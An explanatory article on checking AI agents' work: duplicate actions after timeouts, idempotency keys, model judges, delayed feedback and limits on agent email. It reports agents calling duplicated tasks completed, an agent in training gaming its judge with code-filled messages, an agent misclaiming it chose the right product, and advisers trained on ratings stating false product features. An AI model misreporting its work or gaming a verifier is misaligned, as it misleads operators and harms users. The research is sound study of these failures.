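| It was still on its way and took effect after 90 seconds | A timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

When only the confirmation was lost, these models nearly always checked whether the request had taken effect before retrying, and found that it had. Two weaker models created duplicates in 18% of such runs. When the request was still on its way, checking first didn't help because the request hadn't taken effect yet.

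In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to announce a product on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It checked the recent posts, saw no announcement and posted it again. The original post went up 90 seconds after the first request, so the announcement appeared twice, and the agent reported the task as completed. On the same task with the same fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the human operator for help, and the announcement appeared once.

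The rate was 74% or 75% for all six models, because an agent that sees only a success message has nothing to react to. It mostly reflects how many of the simulated actions were safe to repeat, so other services would produce a different rate.

In Li's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the 1,279 runs that produced a duplicate. In 80%, they also listed no action as uncertain. These reports differ from the false successes that Advani measured, because the requested post or email did exist. The agent often had no sign of the second copy, so an operator has to count the posts or emails in the records.

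These percentages don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use, because Li caused the faults on purpose. If one email in 1,000 was still on its way when the timeout came, a 56% duplicate rate would mean about one duplicate for every 1,800 emails. However, every task in the main experiment ended with a sentence asking for each action to happen exactly once, which many real instructions lack. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 58% to 71% for late requests and from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

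### Why checking first is not enough

The timeline below traces the printer email using two delays from Li's simulation. A late request takes effect after 90 seconds, and a sent message can take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. The agent waits two minutes before checking the folder, to allow for the second delay.

| Time | If the first request never arrives | If the first request is late | What the agent sees |
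|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | No email goes out | No email goes out yet | No answer yet |
| 10:00:30 | No change | No change | A timeout |
| 10:01:30 | No change | The first email goes out | Nothing new |
| 10:02:30 | The Sent folder is empty | The folder doesn't show the email yet | An empty folder |
| 10:02:40 | The second request sends the email | The second request sends another copy | Success |
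| Total | 1 email | 2 emails | |

The agent sees the same things in both cases until it has sent the second email, so no rule based on what it sees can make it send again in one case and stop in the other. Li's agents often failed this way. All 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating a late request created a duplicate. Nearly all had waited for the documented lag, but they counted it from the error.

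A longer wait would have prevented this duplicate, but Li proves that no fixed wait prevents all of them. The proof covers actions that have a new effect each time, on a service that can't recognise repeats. Suppose the agent always gets the email sent within some time *T*, even if the first request never arrives. In that case it must send a second request before *T* runs out. Now suppose the first request does arrive, but takes effect after more than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the Sent folder's lag. Until then, the agent sees the same thing as if the request had never arrived, so it sends again, and the first email follows later. For example, an agent that waits an hour before sending again creates a duplicate if the first request takes effect after two hours.

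The agent can avoid a duplicate if the service guarantees that every request takes effect within some time *Δ* or not at all. The agent waits for *Δ* plus the folder's lag, *λ*, after its first request, then checks the folder. If the folder is still empty, the first email will never go out, and sending again is safe. With a first request at 10:00, a bound of five minutes and a lag of two, the agent would check at 10:07. Without a bound, the agent can rule out a duplicate only by not resending, which may leave the email unsent.

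Checking first still prevents many duplicates. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested one model on two simulated office tasks. At the highest fault level, software that checked the records before retrying cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. The comparison somewhat overstates the software's benefit, because the prompt for the agent without it said to retry without checking.

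The check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and the software resends the email only after "false". A builder who copies this design should treat an empty folder as "unknown" while a late email could still appear there.

An agent may also trust a check too much. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 28–31% of unsafe-to-repeat actions when they could check whether the action had already happened, but only 13% when they could not. In 87% of the runs where they could not check, they asked the operator. Li's simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real one might look at the same empty folder as the agent.

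### Idempotency keys

A service can avoid duplicates by recognising repeated requests. An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to every attempt at the same action. The first time a service receives the label, it acts and stores the result. If the label arrives again, the service returns the stored result without acting again. IETF's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft internet standard, sets out this behaviour for web services.

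Both requests for the printer email would carry the same label, such as "printer-notice-17". The mail service would send the email for whichever request arrived first and ignore the other.

Li proves that the service acts exactly once for each key if it never acts twice on the same key and the agent repeats the request until it gets an answer. This holds even when a request is late or arrives twice, because every copy carries the same key. If one request contains a batch of actions, the service must also be able to resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

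In Li's original setup, only billing and one social platform accepted keys. When Li extended keys to every action that was unsafe to repeat, the overall duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%. One of the four was a weaker model, so some of the starting rates below are higher than those of the six strongest models.

| Fault | Original set-up | Keys for every unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
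| Confirmation lost | 9% | 4% |
| Misleading server error | 21% | 6% |
| Request still on its way | 61% | 9% |
| Batch interrupted halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

The agents attached keys in 98% of these runs, although their instructions didn't mention keys. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents repeated a late request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries created a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those ended in a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates.

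Agents can also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one after a timeout. Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time. The test covered four tasks with a planted decoy, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. A builder can avoid this mistake by having the software around the agent create the key, store it and attach it to every attempt.

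The software that sends the model's requests can also cause duplicates, because many programs automatically repeat failed requests. When Li added this feature, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software sent copies before the model saw any error. Builders should turn off automatic retries for actions that are unsafe to repeat and have no idempotency key.

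Many agents reach their tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a July revision under which software should reissue a request with a new ID if the connection breaks before the answer arrives. The tool can't recognize the repeat from the new ID, and the listed changes include no standard idempotency key. Li recommends adding one to the standard. Until then, each tool has to define its own.

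### What to do after a timeout

For an action that is unsafe to repeat, a builder can set these choices in order:

1. If the service accepts idempotency keys and the first request carried one, repeat the request with the same key and the same contents.
2. If not, but the service guarantees how late a request can take effect, wait for that time plus any lag in the records. Then check, and send again only if the effect is missing.
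3. Otherwise, don't send again. Report the outcome as uncertain, or ask someone who can find out.

The first choice has a time limit, because services eventually delete old keys. The payment company Stripe keeps them for at least 24 hours. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers not to retry after that with either the old key or a new one, but to look up what happened or contact support. It also warns that a payment may have gone through even if the server returned an error.

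Waiting works well when the bound is short. When every late request in Li's tests took 90 seconds, agents with an assumed bound of two minutes succeeded without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even an assumed bound of one hour brought this down to 84%, and the average run took about 50 minutes of simulated time. With keys, agents reached 92% in under a minute.

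When an agent reports uncertainty instead of retrying, some work stays undone. If the printer email never went out, nobody on the third floor will know about the fault until someone acts on the agent's report. Two copies of an urgent warning may be better than none, and the requester can decide this in advance. In other cases, the report should let a person take over. For example, the agent could report that it requested the email at 10:00, got no confirmation, found nothing in the Sent folder at 10:02 and has not sent it again.

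A safeguard can discourage agents from asking for help. In Li's tests, GPT-6 Sol was told that a safeguard would check before any identical retry. When requests were late, the model then asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The safeguard also couldn't detect requests still in transit.

The verifier also has to accept an honest report of uncertainty. If it fails such a report but passes a duplicate, the agent still does better by sending again. Liu and colleagues avoid this by giving one score for whether the agent had good grounds to retry and another for what happened afterwards. In their view, a retry is justified only if a valid key protects it, or if there is proof that the first request had no effect and never will. An empty search result does not prove this. An agent that sends again without a key may still end up with exactly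 one email, but only because the first request happened to fail.

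## Judging whether the requester wanted the outcome

Idempotency keys and comparisons of records can help ensure that an agent opens exactly one printer ticket with the right contents. An operator has four ways to find out whether the office manager wanted that ticket. The agent can ask the manager before acting, a person can inspect the result, a model judge can inspect it using a rubric, or the operator can wait to see whether anyone uses, cancels or regrets the ticket.

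Asking the requester first can prevent an unwanted effect. Inspection usually happens too late to prevent one, unless the agent stops at a draft. Waiting prevents nothing, but it gives the operator the best evidence because people have seen the consequences by then.

### Asking before the agent acts

Asking the requester helps only if the question names the thing they might refuse. Suppose the manager asks an agent to buy a kettle for the office, and the shop offers a warranty at checkout. The manager will probably say yes to "Shall I complete the order?" whether or not the warranty is in the basket. "Shall I buy the kettle for £35 and add a £12 warranty?" lets the manager refuse the warranty and still get the kettle.

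The agent also has to notice when it needs to ask the requester a question. *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta set in a simulated smartphone, has 160 tasks that are impossible, contradictory or open to several readings. In one, the user wants a yoga session in the calendar at 6 p.m. on six consecutive days and asks the agent to check back if anything conflicts. The best model tested, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting, passed 51.9% of these tasks, and no other company's model passed more than 27.3%, though newer models may do better. The tasks explicitly told the agent to report such problems, but the models tended to act on the first reading that seemed valid.

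Asking too many questions burdens the user, so Cao and colleagues count the messages a user has to send during a task. They point out that benchmarks usually score a success that took 20 turns the same as one that took 3. A manager who has to confirm every field of every ticket may also start approving without reading.

Sometimes the requester doesn't know the answer. A manager who hasn't heard about the replacement printer would say yes to any question about the ticket, so the agent would have to ask the technician or someone at the printer.

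### What people miss when they inspect a result

People often disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), outside annotators judged 106 runs of a web-browsing agent. Two people who judged the same run agreed on its outcome 79.6% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

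The annotators then saw a model judge's verdict and reasons, and changed 16.6% of their verdicts on the outcome. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. One annotator admitted giving "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". In one of those runs, the user wanted the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set sensible filters, so the annotator trusted its choice, but a cheaper car was visible in the filtered list.

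These annotators had practised on ten example runs and were being paid to look closely. A manager glancing at a receipt would probably miss more. Comparing records can produce a short list of everything the agent changed, which would make the manager's job easier.

Careful inspection is also slow. To test model judges in *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people check 850 recordings of computer work against instructions that the recordings were not supposed to satisfy. Each check took 15 minutes on average. GPT-5.5, the most accurate judge in the test, cost about 40 cents per recording.

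### Microsoft's Universal Verifier

The model judge that changed the annotators' minds was the Universal Verifier, which Microsoft published in April 2026. It judges a run from the task, the agent's actions and final answer, and the screenshots taken along the way. In outline, it works like this:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, without seeing what the agent did, and gives each criterion a maximum number of points.
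2. A model rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and the software keeps the most relevant few per criterion.
3. A model extracts evidence from those screenshots and drops any criterion whose condition did not arise. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the criterion for ordinary ones counts only when the organic ones are out of stock.
4. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions alone, then again with the screenshots. Where the agent's claims and the screenshots conflict, the screenshots win.
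5. A separate pass looks for unrequested actions with material effects that the rubric did not foresee, and deducts points for them.
6. A model decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.
7. A model lists the failures and the step at which each occurred.

For one run with 47 screenshots, this took 65 model calls. The operator can also repeat the last scoring steps several times and take the median score and the majority verdict.

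The result is two separate scores. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome score is yes or no. If the kettle is out of stock and the agent reports this, it can get full marks for process but still fail on outcome, because the manager has no kettle.

The two scores also differ when the agent buys the right kettle and adds the warranty without asking. Suppose the manager set a limit of £40 for the kettle, and the verifier awards these points:

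| Criterion | Available | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| Find a kettle that fits the description | 3 | 3 |
| Keep the kettle's price under £40 | 2 | 2 |
| Have it delivered to the office | 2 | 2 |
| Complete the order | 3 | 3 |
| Added by the side-effect pass: buy nothing else | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |

The process score is 10/12, or 0.83, which passes because Rosset and colleagues treat 0.8 or more as a success. The run still fails on outcome, because they assume users won't forgive an extra purchase such as a warranty.

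The process verdict depends on how heavily the verifier weights the side effect. If the last criterion were worth 4 points, the score would drop to 10/14, or 0.71, and the run would fail on process as well as outcome. A developer who trained a model on the process score alone would still give the warranty run most of the reward.

The Universal Verifier also counts a run as a success on both scores if the agent asks for necessary information that the task lacks, or stops before a payment that the user has not authorised. An agent that stops before a payment despite having permission fails on both.

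### Rubrics that ask for the wrong thing

A model that writes a rubric may add requirements that the user never stated. In one task, the user wanted a live music event in Nashville from the ticket site Eventbrite, and some songs by its performers from Spotify. An early version of the verifier also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without the three added criteria, the same work scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

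Invented criteria can do more harm in training, because the model learns to meet them. Extra links in a message are fairly harmless, but if the rubric for a printer ticket included an invented requirement to notify everyone on the floor, training would reward the agent for sending an email nobody asked for.

A criterion can also measure something close to the request but different from it. When a user asked how many people work remotely, one rubric accepted the number of remote job advertisements. If criteria depend on each other, an agent can lose points twice for one mistake. For example, if one criterion requires the right neighbourhood and the next requires a hotel there, an agent that picks the wrong neighbourhood fails both. The Universal Verifier therefore judges the hotel search as if the agent's chosen neighbourhood were correct.

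In early versions of the verifier, a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already met. Writing the rubric from the task alone removed this bias. But a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong, so the verifier needs a separate pass for side effects.

Specific instructions helped the judge more than general advice. Asking the judge whether a reasonable user would call the output useful worked better than telling it to be reasonable about minor issues. However, with identical prompts, the judge's agreement with people ranged from a kappa of 0.64 to 0.71 across trials, so a single trial can't show whether a small change in wording helped.

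An operator could also show the rubric to the requester before the run. The manager would quickly spot an invented requirement to email the whole floor, and could add that the kettle should come without extras.

### How well the verifier agrees with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two earlier judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. They used 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's annotators and the 106 labelled by the outside annotators, and treated the labels as correct.

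| Judge and model | Kappa, Microsoft's labels | False positive rate | Kappa, outside labels | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

Much of the drop in false positives came from the newer model. Switching the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false positive rate on Microsoft's runs from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of good runs it rejected from 24% to 44%. The Universal Verifier had a lower false positive rate and rejected 32% of the good runs, so its design also seems to help.

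The figures in the last row probably overstate the verifier's performance. Its designer repeatedly tested new versions on Microsoft's 140 runs, so those runs are not an independent test. The outside labels in the table are the ones annotators gave after seeing the verifier's verdicts. Against their original labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs they had passed.

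The researchers conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. That is true for the revised labels, but on the original labels, two people agreed with each other noticeably better than the verifier agreed with them. Some revisions corrected real oversights, as in the Porsche case, while others may have been deference to a confident explanation, and the study can't separate the two. The low false positive rate is better supported, because it was 5% even against the original labels.

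Even so, that rate is weak evidence of how well the verifier catches side effects such as unwanted warranties. On the benchmark that supplied Microsoft's 140 runs, the verifier found about one side effect per 100 runs by the same agent, so the 140 runs may have contained only one or two.

### Tests that contain more side effects

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' answers with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents, covering success, side effects and repeated actions. The judges, which are now well out of date, found between 31.9% and 91.7% of the side effects, but only 6.6–14.1% of their warnings were correct. The judge that found the most, based on GPT-4o, raised about 12 false alarms for every real side effect. The wording of the question may be partly responsible, since it covered unnecessary actions that "could lead to" side effects and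 so encouraged the judges to speculate.

*AgentHorizon*, from October 2026, tests newer judges on recordings of people instead of agents. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers created failures by swapping the instructions within a pair, so that each recording showed competent, finished work on a slightly different request. After review, the benchmark had 523 correct matches and 850 mismatches.

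The researchers sorted the mismatches by what had gone wrong and labeled 232 of them "Bad Side Effect", meaning the person achieved the goal but also did something unrequested that created cost, risk, exposure or work to undo. In one recording, a person updated a project in the planning tool Trello and posted a message to a Slack channel for all staff. Under the swapped instruction, all staff were the wrong audience for that message. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the recording, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

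GPT-5.5 did best on these 232 recordings, but identified only 24.1% of them as side effects. Claude Opus 4.7 identified 12.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.3%.

GPT-5.5 may have rejected some of the other three-quarters too. A recording counted as identified only if the judge both failed it and chose the right category, so rejecting it for another reason didn't count. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, but its other figures give a minimum rejection rate. The harder part of the benchmark had 301 mismatches, including 107 side effects, and GPT-5.5 wrongly passed about 30 of the 301. Even if all 30 were side effects, it rejected about 77 of the 107, or 72%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 31%.

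GPT-5.5 therefore usually noticed that something was wrong but mislabelled it, for example as a misunderstood instruction. That may be enough to decide whether a run passes, but it is less useful for cleaning up, because an operator who reads "misunderstood instruction" may not realise that a message has gone to all staff. GPT-5.5 also rejected 28% of the correct recordings in the harder part.

These results can't be compared directly with Microsoft's. A false positive rate of 1% and an identification rate of 24.1% measure different things, because identification requires the judge to name the kind of failure. Side effects made up 17% of the recordings in *AgentHorizon* but only about 1% of comparable runs in Microsoft's study. The *AgentHorizon* failures were designed to be near misses, while real agents also get stuck, crash or give up, and those failures are easier to spot. Nobody ran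 the Universal Verifier on the *AgentHorizon* recordings, so it is unknown whether its separate pass for side effects would have done better than a general prompt.

*AgentHorizon* shows that a successful-looking ending is weak evidence that an agent did what was requested. When the researchers withheld the instruction, one judge called about 99% of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched the instruction. When it had the instruction but only the final screenshot, it did no better than chance. A judge needs both the request and a record of the whole run.

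Comparing the records first would let an operator ask the judge about each unexplained change separately, for example by asking whether the user wanted a message to all staff. *AgentHorizon* did not test this because it gave its judges only screenshots and a log of actions.

### Approval without a useful result

Judges can accept an agent's claims too readily. In *AgentRewardBench*, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row but wrote that it had picked the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. The agent had misread the page, but training can teach agents to exploit this weakness in judges.

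This happened in training runs that used the *Gaia2* verifier as the reward. The verifier compares each change the agent makes with an expected one. It requires exact matches for details such as an email's ID, and uses a model judge to decide whether free text, such as a message body, is equivalent to the expected text. On search tasks, the only expected change is a final message giving the user the answer.

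The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code. In one example, it had to find the contact who shared the most events with the user. It wrote that it could now count the events, then added a long string of nested conditions and never named a contact. The code overwhelmed the judge, which passed the message. A check that the agent had sent a message would also have passed, because the message was real, but the user would have learned nothing from it.

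The researchers fixed this by adding a second check on the text's style that did not depend on the task, which stopped the exploit in later training runs. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 runs, compared with 72% for a model judge without the exact checks. These figures are reassuring about ordinary mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about an agent in training, which keeps trying new messages and is rewarded whenever one gets past the verifier. A developer can look for new exploits by having people read a sample of the highest-scoring runs throughout training.

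People can also approve of a result that does them no good. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models to advise shoppers, using a larger model in place of the human evaluator. When the evaluator rated the advice right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the benefit to the shopper fell. One model told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, when none did. The false claim made the advice look more helpful when it was rated.

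### Feedback after the consequences

Liang and colleagues delayed the rating until the evaluator had seen a simulation of what followed from the advice. A model simulates what the shopper does and what happens next, such as buying the television and finding that it lacks 8K.

The reason this helps can be written in two lines. Let *s* be the facts, such as whether the television has 8K, and let *z* be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. *U*(*s*, *z*) is the benefit the shopper can expect, given those facts and the choice that *z* leads to. Then

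value before the outcome = average of *U*(*s*, *z*) with *s* drawn from *b*(*z*),

value after the outcome = average of *U*(*s*, *z*) with *s* drawn from *P*.

In the first line, *b*(*z*) is the shopper's belief about the facts, which the adviser can make more favorable by exaggerating. In the second, *P* is the simulator's estimate, made without access to the conversation. The adviser can still influence what the shopper buys, but it can't raise the rating by giving the shopper false beliefs about the product.

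The researchers then tested both kinds of model on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, asked a model about the products and decided whether to buy one. Participants rated the model, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated the model again. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

Their measure of benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Someone who paid £500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost £400 would score 0.8.

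| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two models were almost identical, so an operator who collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either model. The ratings differed once people knew what they had bought.

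The study is limited because the researchers assigned the requirements, wrote the adviser's answers in advance, and made the outcome depend on one or two facts about a product. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that unfold over several stages. The models also gave advice instead of acting on records, so applying the result to agents that open tickets or place orders is an inference.

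An operator of such an agent often doesn't need a simulation, because the real consequences arrive within days. The technician who finds a new printer on the third floor can close the ticket as unnecessary, but until then no check of the ticket would show a problem. The manager who approved the kettle order may notice the £12 warranty only on the next card statement. The operator could catch both cases by waiting a week and asking the people who knew about them a question such as "Would you ask for this again?"

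Use, reversal and regret are imperfect signals. A spare key that nobody uses may still have been worth ordering, and someone may return a good kettle because the office is moving. In the gym case, nobody complained about the agent's early bookings, probably because nobody noticed them. Rewarding an agent for effects that people leave in place could teach it to choose changes that are hard to notice or tedious to cancel. A requester may also be happy with a mailing that annoyed everyone who received it.

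Another drawback is delay. A model in training may complete thousands of tasks before the first return arrives, so developers will often need a judge to provide the immediate reward. They can use later feedback to check that judge. Suppose it passed 200 purchases by agents, and people later returned 12 of them. If people return 2% of similar purchases that staff make themselves, about 4 of the 12 would have been returned anyway. The other 8 are a rough estimate of how many unwanted purchases the judge passed, not counting any that people kept because returning them was too much trouble.

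## Counting the cost to recipients and limiting volume

To judge whether a mailing was worth sending, an operator has to count both the benefit to the requester and the burden on recipients. Asking the requester isn't enough, even weeks later, because strangers bear most of the burden.

### What 300 emails are worth

Suppose a small company asks an agent to email 300 strangers about a new product. Three of them (1%) welcome the email, and each welcome email is worth $20. Everyone spends a minute reading it, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. A verifier that counts sent emails records 300 successes, but the net value is

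3 × $20 − 300 × $0.50 = $60 − $150 = −$90.

More generally, suppose an agent sends *N* emails and a share *w* of them is welcome. If each welcome email is worth *v* and every email costs its reader *c*, the net value is *N* · (*w* · *v* − *c*). This is positive only if *w* is greater than *c*/*v*, which is 2.5% here. *N* doesn't affect this condition, so if *w* is below that threshold, sending more emails of the same quality increases the loss.

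The company, by contrast, gains $57 if it keeps the whole $20 and pays one cent to send each email, because it earns $60 and spends $3. It would break even with only one recipient in 2,000 welcoming the email.

The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Net value of 300 emails | Share that must be welcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$90 | 2.5% |
| Readers delete the email in 6 seconds | +$45 | 0.25% |
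| A welcome email is worth $5 | −$135 | 10% |
| A welcome email is worth $100 | +$150 | 0.5% |
| 3% of the emails are welcome | +$30 | 2.5% |
| The email also annoys 2% of readers, at a cost of $5 each | −$120 | 3% |

The second row is the best defence of mass email, since many people do delete junk in seconds, but that defence doesn't apply to work that recipients have to examine. If a code change takes half an hour to review at $60 an hour and a useful one is worth $100, at least 30% of the changes must be useful to cover the cost of reviewing them all.

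### What recipients' reactions can show

To use this formula, an operator needs to estimate how many of the agent's effects are welcome. Recipients provide some evidence when they reply, merge a change, uphold a claim, opt out or complain, but most do none of these things.

Suppose three of the 300 recipients write to say thanks, three ask the company to stop, and 294 don't answer. Between 1% and 99% of the emails could have been welcome, so the net value is between −$90 and +$5,790. A survey would narrow that range, but it would also be another unsolicited email to the same people. When nobody asked for the message, it is reasonable to count silence as no benefit, because the recipients never agreed to spend their time on it. That assumption is less reasonable when the recipient asked for the message, since a manager who requested a weekly report may read it every Monday without ever commenting.

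Positive reactions can also mislead. Some replies ask the sender to stop, some merged changes do nothing, and the share of claims upheld can change because the standard for upholding them changed.

An agent can also raise its acceptance rate by choosing easy cases. Suppose one coding agent submits 50 spelling corrections and maintainers merge 45 (90%), while another submits 20 bug fixes and they merge 10 (50%). If a merged spelling correction is worth $1 and each submission takes $2 of a maintainer's time to review, the first agent's work has a net value of 45 − 100 = −$55. If a merged bug fix is worth $100 and each submission takes $20 to review, the second agent's work has a net value of 1,000 − 400 = $600. Acceptance rates are therefore more useful for comparing agents on the same kind of task, and an operator should also consider reviewing time.

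### Gmail's and Yahoo's complaint limits

Large mail providers already use recipients' reactions to limit what senders can do. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who has sent close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A sender who does this once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1% and never to let it reach 0.3%.

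As the rate rises above 0.1%, fewer and fewer of the sender's messages reach inboxes. Above 0.3%, the sender also loses access to Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven consecutive days. Marketing messages must include a one-click way to unsubscribe.

Yahoo also tells bulk senders to keep their complaint rate below 0.3%, according to the email security company Palisade, which checked the rules in July 2026. Yahoo evaluates mail continuously and may delay messages from domains with a high complaint rate. Blueshift's *Yahoo sender guidelines* adds that a sudden burst of complaints can lead Yahoo to block or slow a sender's mail, whereas Gmail uses a daily rate.

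These limits catch mailings that anger many people, but they can miss a mailing that wastes most recipients' time. If the company sends its email to 5,000 people and 1% welcome it, the net value is $1,000 − $2,500 = −$1,500. If four people report it as spam, the complaint rate is 0.08%, which is below both of Google's limits. Few annoyed people complain. If one in 50 does, four complaints mean the email annoyed about 200 people.

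Small senders are harder to judge. One complaint per 300 emails is a rate of 0.33%, but someone who sends 300 emails a day isn't a bulk sender. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, the page where senders check their compliance may leave out data on days with little outgoing mail, to protect users' privacy. An agent that writes to a few dozen strangers a day may therefore get no warning. Google's rules also don't cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, which organisations use, so the rules may not protect the charities, journalists and help desks that agents often write to.

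A sender can also lower its complaint rate without improving the unwanted emails. Suppose a shop sends 4,000 receipts and 1,000 advertisements from the same address, and four people report an advertisement. The rate is 0.4% for the advertisements but only 0.08% for all the shop's mail. An easy opt-out may also reduce complaints, since Google says people are more likely to report unwanted messages that lack one. But a one-click opt-out removes the person only from that message's mailing list, so an agent that creates a new list for every campaign could keep writing to someone who has opted out several times.

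Senders may also treat a limit as an allowance. emailexpert's *Gmail’s 0.1% spam threshold just became a warning, not a target* reports that many marketers considered spam rates between 0.1% and 0.3% acceptable. Google's dashboard now shows a warning above 0.1%.

A high complaint rate is a good reason to stop an agent, while a low one is weak evidence that anyone wanted its messages.

### Limits before the agent acts

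Recipients can complain or opt out only after a message has taken their time. Operators can also limit contact in advance by requiring the recipient's consent, capping the number of messages, charging for them or having a person approve each draft.

The strictest of these is opt-in contact, where an agent writes only to people who have agreed to hear from it. The AI Village's operators chose a version of it when they banned unsolicited email. In the example, it would block all 300 emails, including the three welcome ones. Recipients can reduce this loss by saying in advance what they want to receive. For instance, curl invites strangers to report vulnerabilities, which is how it learned of the serious flaw in September. But agreeing to receive reports doesn't limit how many arrive, and curl still had to stop accepting them for a month.

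A cap on the number of emails always limits the loss, but it creates value only if the agent chooses recipients well. If the company's agent may send only 30 emails and picks recipients at random, the expected net value is $6 − $15 = −$9. If it works out who is likely to be interested and includes all three people who would welcome the email, the net value is $60 − $15 = +$45.

A cap on messages per recipient stops an agent from writing to one maintainer ten times, but not from writing once to each of 300 people. It also fails if ten agents from the same company each write to that maintainer once, so the company needs one shared record of whom its agents have contacted.

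A fee makes the sender pay for the recipient's time. If the company had to pay $0.50 per email, it would spend $153 to earn $60 and would not send them. A deposit, which the sender gets back when the recipient welcomes the message, can be smaller. With a deposit of $0.25 per email, the company would lose $74.25 on the 297 unwelcome ones, more than the $57 it would otherwise gain.

That calculation assumes the company loses the deposit whenever a recipient stays silent. If it loses the deposit only when someone objects, and 15 people do, the deposit must exceed $3.80 to make the mailing unprofitable. Both methods favour senders with money, as fees for public services do. They also affect an agent's behaviour only if the charge counts against its score or budget. Ending a reward changes the same calculation by reducing what the sender gains, as curl tried to do when it ended its bounty.

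### Whether reviewers still read what they approve

Having a person approve each draft is the most flexible limit because the reviewer can let the three welcome emails through and stop the rest. But if each review takes a minute, 300 drafts cost $150 of the reviewer's time, as much as the recipients would have spent reading them. Even with a perfect reviewer, the net value would be $60 − $150 − $1.50 = −$91.50. Approving each draft makes sense when a mistake costs much more than a review, or when the agent proposes only a few messages.

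The reviewer also has to stay attentive. The best evidence on this comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, and Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment.

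Researchers hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. A model that automatically checks commands blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had let through.

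The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic published the results when it made the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to explain by these limitations, and it matters for any operator planning to approve messages one at a time. If 12 of 300 drafts were harmful, a reviewer who caught 5% of them would probably find one at most.

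The experiment doesn't show that an automatic check can replace the reviewer for unwanted email. Its commands were dangerous, and a model may recognise those much more easily than a polite message that nobody wants.

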